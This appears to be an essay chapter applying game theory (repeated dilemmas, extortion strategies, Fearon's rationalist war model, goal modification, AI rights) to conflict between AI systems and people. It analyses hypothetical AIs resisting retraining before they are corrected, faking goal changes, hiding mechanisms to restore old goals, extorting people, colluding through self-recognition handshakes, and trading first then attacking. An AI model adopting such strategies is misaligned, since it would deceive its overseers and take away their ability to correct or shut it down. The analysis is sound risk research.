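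| Continuation probability | Average number of rounds | A's total if it cooperates | A's total if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

The threshold is higher if B punishes less severely. Suppose B plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A can defect, cooperate for one round while B retaliates, and defect again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is two-thirds here.

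Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A expects B to defect from the start, A does best by defecting too. With the payoffs used in the experiments by Proto and colleagues, the threshold was only 8%, yet students seldom cooperated when the chance of another round was 50%.

### Short horizons, hidden defections and weak victims

Cooperation breaks down if both agents know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known and finite.

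An impatient agent has a short horizon even in a long relationship. If A counts the next round's payoff at half its value and the continuation probability is 0.9, then A's overall weight on the next round is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold. An agent that can return under a new identity, without being recognised, also has a short horizon.

Hidden defections raise the threshold. Let q be the chance that B notices when A defects, and suppose that B goes on cooperating if it notices nothing. A gains 2 by defecting. If B notices, A loses 2 in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation therefore pays only if

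q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

When δ is 0.9, B has to notice at least 11% of defections for honesty to be worthwhile. If B notices only 5%, the two agents need to expect to play at least about 21 rounds.

Weak retaliation has a similar effect. In the original condition, P is A's payoff when B retaliates as harshly as it can. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is 3 or more, A can exploit B indefinitely, and no continuation probability is high enough to deter it. People fear this situation with an AI that no longer needs them.

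### Axelrod's tournaments

The condition specifies when cooperation can last, but not which strategy an agent should use when it doesn't know what its partner will do. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Overview of strategies*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod software library, lists 14 entries plus one program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first.

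Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament. It drew 62 entries, whose designers knew what had won before, and Tit for Tat won again. It never defects first, so it can at best draw any single match. It won on total points because it established mutual cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the four properties that Axelrod found in successful strategies. These strategies don't defect first, they retaliate, they forgive a partner who reforms, and they are easy to understand.

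In a follow-up, Axelrod treated the second tournament as an ecosystem. Programs that scored well became more common in the next generation and those that scored badly became rarer, but no new variants appeared. Tit for Tat became the most common. A program called Harrington is more relevant to whether evolution penalises exploitation. It was the only program in the top fifteen that ever defected first, and for about two hundred generations it spread by exploiting programs that were slow to retaliate. Then its victims began to die out. Harrington scored poorly against the remaining programs and had died out too by about the thousandth generation.

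Selection eventually penalised the exploiter, but only after the exploiter had helped to wipe out all the programs it could exploit. If people resemble those programs, competition may not remove exploitative AI in time to protect them.

Noise weakens Tit for Tat badly. Suppose two copies of it are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the pair in the long run spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player averages 2.25.

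One fix is to let some defections go unpunished, as Generous Tit for Tat does. The other is a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, both receive 1, and both go back to cooperating.

Later tournaments have been much larger. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained strategies all won standard tournaments against those opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well in every setting. Tit for Tat's two victories depended partly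 on which other strategies had entered.

### The folk theorem permits bad equilibria too

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The one-shot dilemma has only one, mutual defection, but the repeated game has an enormous number. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the others could force on them. In the cluster game, B can always guarantee itself an average of 1 by defecting, so almost any feasible division that gives both agents more than 1 can be stable.

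Mutual cooperation at 3 each is one such outcome. In a more exploitative one, A defects in every second round while B cooperates throughout, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for ever. This is a bad deal for B, but refusing it would leave B with 1. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the arrangement is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by deviating. Permanent mutual defection is always an equilibrium too.

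*Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence* argues that intelligent agents interacting over time will find that treating others as they'd like to be treated is the optimal policy, and that the real danger is an AI too stupid to discover this. The folk theorem gives the argument some support, since lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium. But if the Golden Rule means cooperating whatever the other side does, it isn't an equilibrium, because the best reply to someone who never retaliates is to defect every time. Cooperating only with those who cooperate can be an equilibrium, but so can A's arrangement with B. Intelligence may help two agents find an equilibrium, but it doesn't give them a reason to pick the fair one, and A has an incentive to hold out for the one that gives it 4.

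### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can enforce an unfair division alone. Until then, a defender of cooperation could reply that B would never accept such a division, because B can punish A as easily as A can punish B. Their result is the strongest formal case for exploitation in repeated games.

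Their extortioner remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each possible outcome. In one version the probabilities are:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, these numbers force the following relation, whatever the partner does:

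extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

Any gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is therefore split three to one in the extortioner's favour. For example, against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13, and back again with probability 7/26. In the long run, switches in each direction are equally frequent, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. The partner then averages (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91, a gain of 0.91, and the extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73, a gain of 2.73.

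If the partner always defects instead, both get 1. The partner's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated partners who kept making small changes that raised their own scores, against an extortioner who demanded five times its partner's gain. Every partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, though Press and Dyson didn't prove that this must always happen. A longer memory doesn't help the partner.

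As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1, at which point the partner has no reason to cooperate.

The victim follows the optimal policy for its environment, so a better optimiser would only give in sooner. An AI that maximises its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment is the ideal victim, and another AI that knew how it learned would have good reason to extort it.

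Press and Dyson point out that a partner who realises the extortioner could change its strategy can refuse to cooperate and hold out for better terms. The dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. But resistance is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy. Two players who both know about these strategies can do better by using a related one that lets each set the other's score. They may agree to fix both scores at 3, and neither can then gain by defecting.

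### Extortioners have to live with one another

In a population, a strategy also has to do well against copies of itself, and extortioners don't. The extortioner above never cooperates after a mutual defection, so two of them eventually get stuck there and average 1. Here is what each player in the left-hand column averages in a long game:

| | Against an extortioner | Against Tit for Tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
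|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its partner. Yet in a large population of Tit for Tat players, it scores 1 while they score 3 with one another, so it disappears. Among unconditional cooperators, it spreads at first, then slows down as extortioners meet one another more often. The two types balance when four players in nine are extortioners, so selection doesn't eliminate them. Exploitation can therefore last only while there are victims who never retaliate.

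Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a coercive strategy, related to extortion, that holds every partner's average payoff at exactly 2. It outscores Pavlov when the two meet, averaging about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2. But two coercive players get only 2 each, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov drove the coercive strategy to extinction from every starting mixture that Adami and Hintze tried.

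Without mutation, the coercive strategy could beat some opponents, including a forgiving type that had evolved in earlier simulations. Mutation removed this advantage because the strategy needs precise probabilities, which most of its mutants lacked. When Adami and Hintze seeded populations of 1,024 players with the coercive strategy and let them evolve, it turned into that forgiving type.

Populations playing repeated games can evolve towards either cooperation or defection. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), the outcome depended on how often strategies mutated, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much players remembered.

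Coercion can also become stable if coercive players recognise one another. Adami and Hintze gave coercive players a tag that let them cooperate with each other and coerce everyone else. Against players who always defected, the tagged strategy took over once it made up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learned to recognise and cooperate with one another, the threshold rose to 69%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because victims can evolve to imitate the tag.

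Strategies can evolve the ability to recognise their own copies without anyone designing it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to do well in evolving populations. Some developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies identify one another, and the strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. This result is less comfortable for people who deal with AI, because copies of one model could presumably recognise one another much more easily than prisoner's-dilemma programs can, and would not recognise people as copies.

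### Generosity and the size of the population

If extortion fails in populations, what succeeds? Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the winners were close to the extortioner's mirror image. Extortioners take more than their share of any gain above mutual defection. Generous players bear more than their share of any loss below mutual cooperation:

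R − opponent's average = χ × (R − generous player's average)

Here χ is between 0 and 1. If χ is 0.6 and the generous player scores 1 point below R, the opponent scores only 0.6 below. A generous player therefore never outscores its opponent. The opponent still loses points by defecting, and two generous players get the full reward of mutual cooperation.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no single mutant has a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give it. In a population of N players under weak selection, a generous strategy of this type is robust against every possible opponent if

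χ ≥ (N + 1) / (2N − 1)

For two players the formula gives a minimum of 1, which leaves no room for generosity. The minimum falls to 0.8 for three players and about 0.58 for ten, and it approaches one half for very large populations. So successful players are generous within limits, since being too lenient with opponents invites exploitation.

Extortion works better in small populations. With two players, if only the higher scorer is copied, lowering your rival's score is as useful as raising your own, and an extortioner scoring 3.73 beats a cooperator scoring 1.91. With a hundred players, lowering one opponent's score barely changes your position relative to the other ninety-eight, whereas a high average score helps you against all of them.

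In simulations with 100 players restricted to this family of strategies, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players were nearly absent. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise found that selection favoured extortioners only when populations were small.

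Even a robust strategy can be displaced. When everyone is cooperating, unconditional cooperators do as well as generous players, so they can become common by chance, and extortion then becomes advantageous again.

On this account, the relevant population size is the number of rivals competing for the same success, not the number of AI agents. Three companies fighting over one market are a small population even if each runs a million agents, because each company gains a lot when a rival does badly. Tournaments that reward only first place have a similar problem, since they make it worthwhile to hurt the runner-up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants without encouraging them to harm each other.

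The second exception may matter more. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) notes that extortioners have better prospects when the two players belong to separate populations. Extortioners did poorly mainly because they had to play one another. If AI systems extorted people but not one another, they would avoid that penalty.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a simulation of 80 hosts, each carrying 25 symbionts (organisms that live in close association with a host). When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved much faster, the hosts eventually extorted them into cooperating. The faster-evolving side gives in because cooperating increases its payoff while the slower side's strategy hardly changes.

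Taken literally, this would favour people, because they change more slowly than AI does. But a company can keep its agent's strategy fixed and leave its customers to adapt.

### Does turn-taking refute Bostrom?

Much of the worry about powerful AI is that it would take resources people need, but the prisoner's dilemma involves no scarce resource. Christopher Santos-Lang has studied games about dividing scarce resources. He argues that hoarding loses, and that this falsifies Bostrom's claim that acquiring resources is a convergent goal that could threaten humanity.

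*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) analyses a repeated game with more players than chairs. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction. Everyone picks a chair at the same time, and a player wins the round only if nobody else picked the same one. With five players and four chairs, at most three can win, because at least two must pick the same chair.

Players can settle this in two obvious ways. In a caste system, the highest-ranked players always get the safe chairs and the lowest-ranked always collide. Under turn-taking, players track who owes favours to whom, and those owed the most get the safe chairs next. With five players and four chairs, each player wins 60% of the time under turn-taking.

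Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if the only two strategies are taking turns and sticking to the caste system, everybody ends up taking turns. The proof starts with the lowest-ranked player who sticks to the caste system. That player always loses, since turn-takers keep landing on the same chair, and would do better if everyone took turns. Once that player has switched, the next one up is in the same position. The proof assumes that a player considering the switch can count on the remaining holdouts to switch too.

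Tournaments between programs also suggest that cooperation beats exploitation in repeated games. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* summarises a study by Santos-Lang that simulated several resource games. One was the lifeboat problem, which *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* describes as choosing a boat and hoping that too many others don't choose it. Turn-taking won, and hoarding backfired against advanced turn-takers.

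These results show that hoarding isn't always the best choice. If your rivals can spoil whatever you take, keeping it all may leave you worse off than sharing. This corrects an oversimplified version of the pessimist's argument, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, for several reasons.

The players in the game are equals. Anyone can sit on anyone else's chair, and a player who was going to lose anyway gives up nothing by doing so. Victims can therefore always retaliate effectively with little loss to themselves, which is what cooperation needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Santos-Lang and Homan defend this by saying it's unrealistic to expect fortifications to prevent retribution forever. They may be right, but whether a superintelligent AI could prevent it is the point in dispute, and the game assumes that it couldn't.

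Players also start each round with the same abilities, so winning one chair doesn't help a player win the next. The game therefore can't test Bostrom's concern about resources that an agent can turn into further advantages, for example by using computers to design better computers or to defend the ones it has.

The result also depends on which strategies took part. Santos-Lang thinks the burden is on Bostrom's side to produce a hoarding strategy that beats the champion, and he has published the software so that anyone can try. That's a fair way to run a research programme, but failing to find a better strategy doesn't show that none exists. After Tit for Tat won its second tournament, researchers studied the same game intensively for about three decades before Press and Dyson described extortion.

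*MAD Chairs* contains a promising candidate. With three players and two chairs, turn-taking gives each player a win in one round out of three. If two players shut out the third, each of the two wins half the time. With five players and four chairs, a coalition of four that secretly reshuffles its seats every round wins 75% of the time instead of 60%, and the outsider can't tell whom to punish. The coalition's win rate for n players and m chairs is (2m − n) / m, so with four chairs it only matches turn-taking when there are six players and does worse when there are seven, because the additional outsiders disrupt it. The theorem doesn't cover such coalitions because it allows only the two strategies.

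Even if turn-taking won completely, it might not protect people. The strategy reserves fewer chairs for "non-learners", players who seem unable to follow the rule, so that chairs don't go unused. It still gives them occasional chances to show that they can learn. But according to the summary of the tournaments, the winning strategy requires more bookkeeping than a human mind can manage, and players who don't follow the AI's advice see their share of the resources plummet as more of the other players follow it. People could then get their turn only by relying on an AI to tell them when to take it.

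## Why conflict can occur even when peace pays more

Another argument for peace applies even if the two sides never meet again. Fighting destroys things, so the sides have more to share if they settle than if they fight, and intelligent agents should be able to see this. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), puts this argument into a simple model and uses the model to explain why wars happen anyway.

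### What both sides save by not fighting

Suppose an AI and a group of people both want some data centres worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI has a 70% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins.

On average, the AI would get 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than 60. People would get 30 − 10 = 20, so they can afford to offer up to 80. Both sides prefer every division between those two figures to fighting. In general, if side A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer to settle whenever A's share x satisfies

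p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, which is exactly what a fight would destroy. The first row below is Fearon's own example, with an AI and people in place of his two bargainers:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost to each side | Least the AI accepts | Most that people will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 10 | 60 | 80 |
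| 99% | 1 | 98 | 100 |

Peace is more efficient than war in every row, but in the last row people keep at most 2. Cooperation can therefore produce more than conflict and still leave people with little.

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize finely, that there is one true probability of victory, and that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon thinks the last assumption is reasonable for most national leaders, who want to keep their territory and power, but it is less reasonable for anyone facing ruin. Suppose people need at least 5 to survive. When the AI has a 99% chance of winning, it would accept no settlement that leaves them more than 2. They would die if they settled but have a 1% chance of surviving if they fought, so they would fight, and the bargaining range would be empty.

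Outside such cases, an attacker's expected profit isn't enough to explain a war. An AI with a 70% chance of victory expects to make 60 by fighting, but it could make more by settling. Fearon complains that many earlier theories of war never explain what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal.

### Secrets and bluffs

Each side usually knows more about its own strength than its opponent does. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the AI is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, and an 80% chance that it is weak, with a 40% chance of winning. A fight still costs each side 10. A strong AI would accept 60 and a weak one would accept 30, so people have two sensible offers:

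- **Offer 60.** The AI accepts whether it is strong or weak, and people keep 40.
- **Offer 30.** A weak AI accepts, and people keep 70. A strong AI fights, and people get 20 on average. Taking both possibilities together, they can expect 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.

Perfectly rational people would make the low offer, despite a one-in-five chance of war, because it is still better for them than a higher one. A strong AI would like to tell them how strong it is, but they couldn't trust the claim because a weak AI would say the same thing to get a better offer.

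A side can also weaken itself by proving how strong it is. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians underestimated the Japanese forces, but Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI that proved it could shut down a power grid by revealing the flaw it would exploit would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw.

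Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that political scientists have relied too heavily on secrets to explain war. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do, and Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. So although greater openness would prevent some conflicts between AIs and people, it could also convince one side that no tolerable deal was available.

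### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to fighting a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet many more times can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because a dead victim can't retaliate.

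An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 100. Fighting would cost each side 10, and whichever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 55 to either side, so no division of the prize can give both enough to make waiting worthwhile. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. European leaders who believed strongly in striking first in 1914 had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error.

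A change in the balance of power is a more worrying cause of conflict with AI. Suppose the prize is now an income of 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. People have a 70% chance of beating an AI this year but only a 10% chance from next year, and a war would cost each side 50.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 50 = 650 to people. If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is 100. From next year, it can give them as little as they could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 900 − 50 = 40. Waiting is worth only 140, so they attack.

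A better deal would give people 70 a year and the AI 30. Over the ten years, people would get 700 and the AI would get 300, compared with the 250 it can expect from an immediate war. But the AI can't bind itself to keep to this split once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no future attack.

The roles can also be reversed, since an AI that expects its developers to retrain it next month may have its best chance of resisting today. Governments may face the same problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to argue that such competition creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

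Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different kinds of commitment problem. In the example above, if people's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 67% by next year, waiting could be worth 100 + (0.67 × 900 − 50) = 653, slightly more than fighting now. Slower AI progress could therefore make a peaceful transition easier even if the final balance of power were the same.

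### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some things are hard to split, such as control of a single off switch. Fearon considers this a weak explanation for war because the two sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that the real difficulty is commitment. In the earlier example, the AI has a 70% chance of victory and each side loses 10 by fighting. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 70 to the AI and 30 to people, which is better for both than a war. But if people lost the lottery, they would get nothing, while fighting would still get them 20 on average. Without someone to enforce the result, the loser has no reason to accept it.

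Powell also describes a case in which peace is expensive. Suppose each side has to spend 4 a year on defences to deter the other. Twenty years of peace would cost each side 80, whereas a war might cost 30 and remove the threat for good. Peace would pay more than war if both sides disarmed, but neither could trust the other to do it.

### Could advanced AIs avoid these traps?

Advanced AIs might have ways to build trust that no government has had. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examined the possibilities for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is about as capable as people across most kinds of work.)

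An AI could deal with secrets by letting its opponent inspect a copy of it. If it had a weakness it needed to hide, both sides could make copies that inspected one another and reported back only what the originals needed to reach a deal. Two AIs could also deal with broken promises by jointly building a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why these methods might not be available when needed. An AI that spent months making itself easier to inspect could fall dangerously behind its rivals. AIs might also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another's minds or design trustworthy successors. And very complex systems might be impossible to summarise, so the only way to find out whether one would fight would be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

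Even perfect inspection and binding promises wouldn't prevent every war. Suppose two AIs are dividing something worth 100, and each expects the other to be timid. Each irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets at least 60, before learning that the other has done the same. They can't both get 60, so they fight. Being better able to make commitments can make this problem worse, and it also makes threats more believable.

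Clifton and colleagues suggest some safeguards. An AI could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if its first demand clashed with someone else's. It could also have a "surrogate goal", so it would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owners care about. Blackmailers could then make the harmless threat and expect it to work just as well, and nobody would get hurt if they carried it out.

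Spite makes conflict harder to avoid, because a spiteful AI counts its opponent's losses as gains. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that war would leave it no worse off, but milder spite would still leave fewer settlements that it preferred to fighting. Training can produce spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents instead of for doing well.

Most of these methods would work much better between AIs than between AIs and people. We can't send out copies of ourselves for inspection, and a government can abandon a treaty after an election. AIs might find it easier to make peace with one another than with us. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023), in *The Polarity Problem*, consider what could happen to people if there were several superintelligent AIs. We might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do, or we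 might become a "civilian casualty" of a war between the AIs.

### Changing goals to win trust

A drastic way to make a promise believable is to become an agent that wants to keep it. Bostrom had allowed for this as an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, worked out when it would make sense. Usually, three things have to be true:

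- The AI expects the change to bring better results, judged by its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- The other agents can see at least part of what its goals are.

The main example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers become frightened and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it might break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and it makes its code easier to read. They let it keep running, so it makes more paperclips than if they had switched it off. Much later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it doesn't want to because its goals now include the programmers' wishes.

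An AI could use the same method to drive a hard bargain. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly changed its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both agents had made this change, they would get nothing.

An AI could also protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in, since threatening it would then be pointless. It would first need to decide what counts as blackmail. Someone who refuses to settle for less than $80 looks a bit like a blackmailer, but so does a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

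Becoming honest isn't always an advantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will only raid the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI will lose 5 on average. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker will ignore what it says and raid the fields, and the AI will lose only 2.

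This argument challenges one reading of the orthogonality thesis. Miller and colleagues accept that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, but they deny that this holds in every environment, because a more intelligent AI would see more clearly how changing its goals could help it bargain. If competition were fierce enough, the surviving AIs might end up with nearly identical goals, designed mostly to influence one another.

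Intelligence could therefore push an AI towards goals that others can tolerate, but only while it needs them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals. A weaker one would do better by faking the change, or by hiding a mechanism that would later restore its old goals, than by really changing. People couldn't rule this out with today's language models. Miller and colleagues say their analysis doesn't weaken the case for worrying about AI.

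### Trading with someone you could replace

So far the prize has been a fixed amount, but people and AIs could also create wealth by trading. Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour writing programs or repairing machines:

| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
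| **AI** | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But it could write three programs in the time it takes to make one repair, whereas the person could write only half a program in the time they take to make one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, which means they give up less other work for each repair.

Suppose the AI gives the person one program for each repair. In an hour, the person makes two repairs and gets two programs instead of writing one. The AI saves six minutes and uses them to write six more programs. It gives two to the person and keeps four, so both are better off.

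The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein rely partly on this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect people to remain better than AIs at some valuable tasks for a while. After that, they think AI labour may become so valuable that AIs will still pay people to do less valuable work.

The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the person alive. Suppose the land and energy needed to support the person, per hour of work, could instead run computers that write ten programs. An hour of the person's repairs saves the AI only six programs, so six is the most it would pay. If AIs bid up the price of that land and energy to ten programs, a person with no other income couldn't afford to live, even though every trade was voluntary and benefited both sides.

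The AI might also take the land and energy by force. It would gain ten programs and lose the four it earned from trade, so theft would benefit it unless it expected other losses of more than six programs. If it could use the same resources to run a robot that made ten repairs an hour, those resources would be worth 30 programs to it, and only expected losses above 26 would deter it.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade if both will be there anyway, but not that the stronger party gains by keeping the weaker one around. In this example, trade provides only a small part of the person's protection, and the rest has to come from law, the danger of a fight, or an AI that cares what happens to people.

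### Would legal rights make trade safer than attack?

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely, because an AI is its owner's property and the owner can delete it at will. For example, a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, and since the police and the government would support the company, the AI has a reason to disable them too. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They also point out that the company gets most of the benefit from shutting down its AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

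Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much if it already expected to be deleted. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer cure, rather than a promise not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it. Each deal would make both sides a little richer, and billions of them would make peace worth far more than a victory that ended trade. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

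The proposal is most persuasive for an AI that would attack only because it expected people to delete it. If such an AI could earn and keep its own computing time, it would have a safer way to pursue its goals. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of moderate power, which can resist people but might lose a war. They accept that a much more powerful AI might need nothing from us and have nothing to fear.

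But an AI could move from one category to the other, and trade might help it do so. Suppose an AI values victory over people at 200 and defeat at −100. With a 30% chance of winning, an attack is worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10, so the AI trades. Ten years later, it has used its earnings to buy chips, and its chance of winning has risen to 95%. An attack is now worth 185, so the AI will attack if all future trade is worth only 100. Besides attacking now or trading forever, an AI can trade first and attack later. People who expected this would have Fearon's reason to attack while they still had the advantage.

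Salib and Goldstein think the danger of AIs using their rights to gain power is smaller than it looks, because where the rights would affect an AI's behaviour at all, they expect the effect to be good on balance. They also see the rights as a foundation for legal duties, which could include limits on how much power an AI may acquire. But courts can enforce such limits only against an AI that is weaker than the state.

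The rights would also reduce people's control over which AI systems survive, as would Sutton's idea of treating some AIs as citizens. Trade gives an AI a reason to protect its trading partners, but an AI that bought all its repairs from a thousand engineers would have no commercial reason to spare anyone else.

### Do stronger parties usually leave weaker ones alone?

Brennan-Marquez, drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory, offers a more hopeful generalisation. When powerful agents have conflicting goals, they usually end up helping each other, avoiding each other or ignoring each other:

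- **Mutualism.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents.
- **Avoidance.** People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers generally find it easier to move away than to exterminate jellyfish.
- **Indifference.** People pay almost no attention to most plankton.

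On this view, catastrophe is possible but rare among relationships in nature, and we have no reason to expect AI to be different.

It is hard to decide which relationships between species to count. Most species, such as plankton, want nothing that people have, so our indifference to them is weak evidence of what happens when two parties need the same land or energy. Brennan-Marquez accepts that people have devastated rainforest species without bearing them any ill will. Those species are a better guide than plankton to how we would fare with an AI that wanted to cover farmland with solar panels.

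Brennan-Marquez replies that greater capability makes every option easier. An AI that could easily exterminate people could also easily avoid them or find ways to work with them, so we have no reason to expect the relative difficulty of these options to change. But not knowing which option will become easier fastest isn't a reason to think they will all become easier at the same rate. Suppose eliminating a rival takes 1,000 units of resources and avoiding it takes 10 a year. Over fifty years avoidance takes 500 units, so it is the better choice. If new technology reduces elimination to 10 units and avoidance to 5 a year, avoidance takes 250 units over the same period, far more than elimination.

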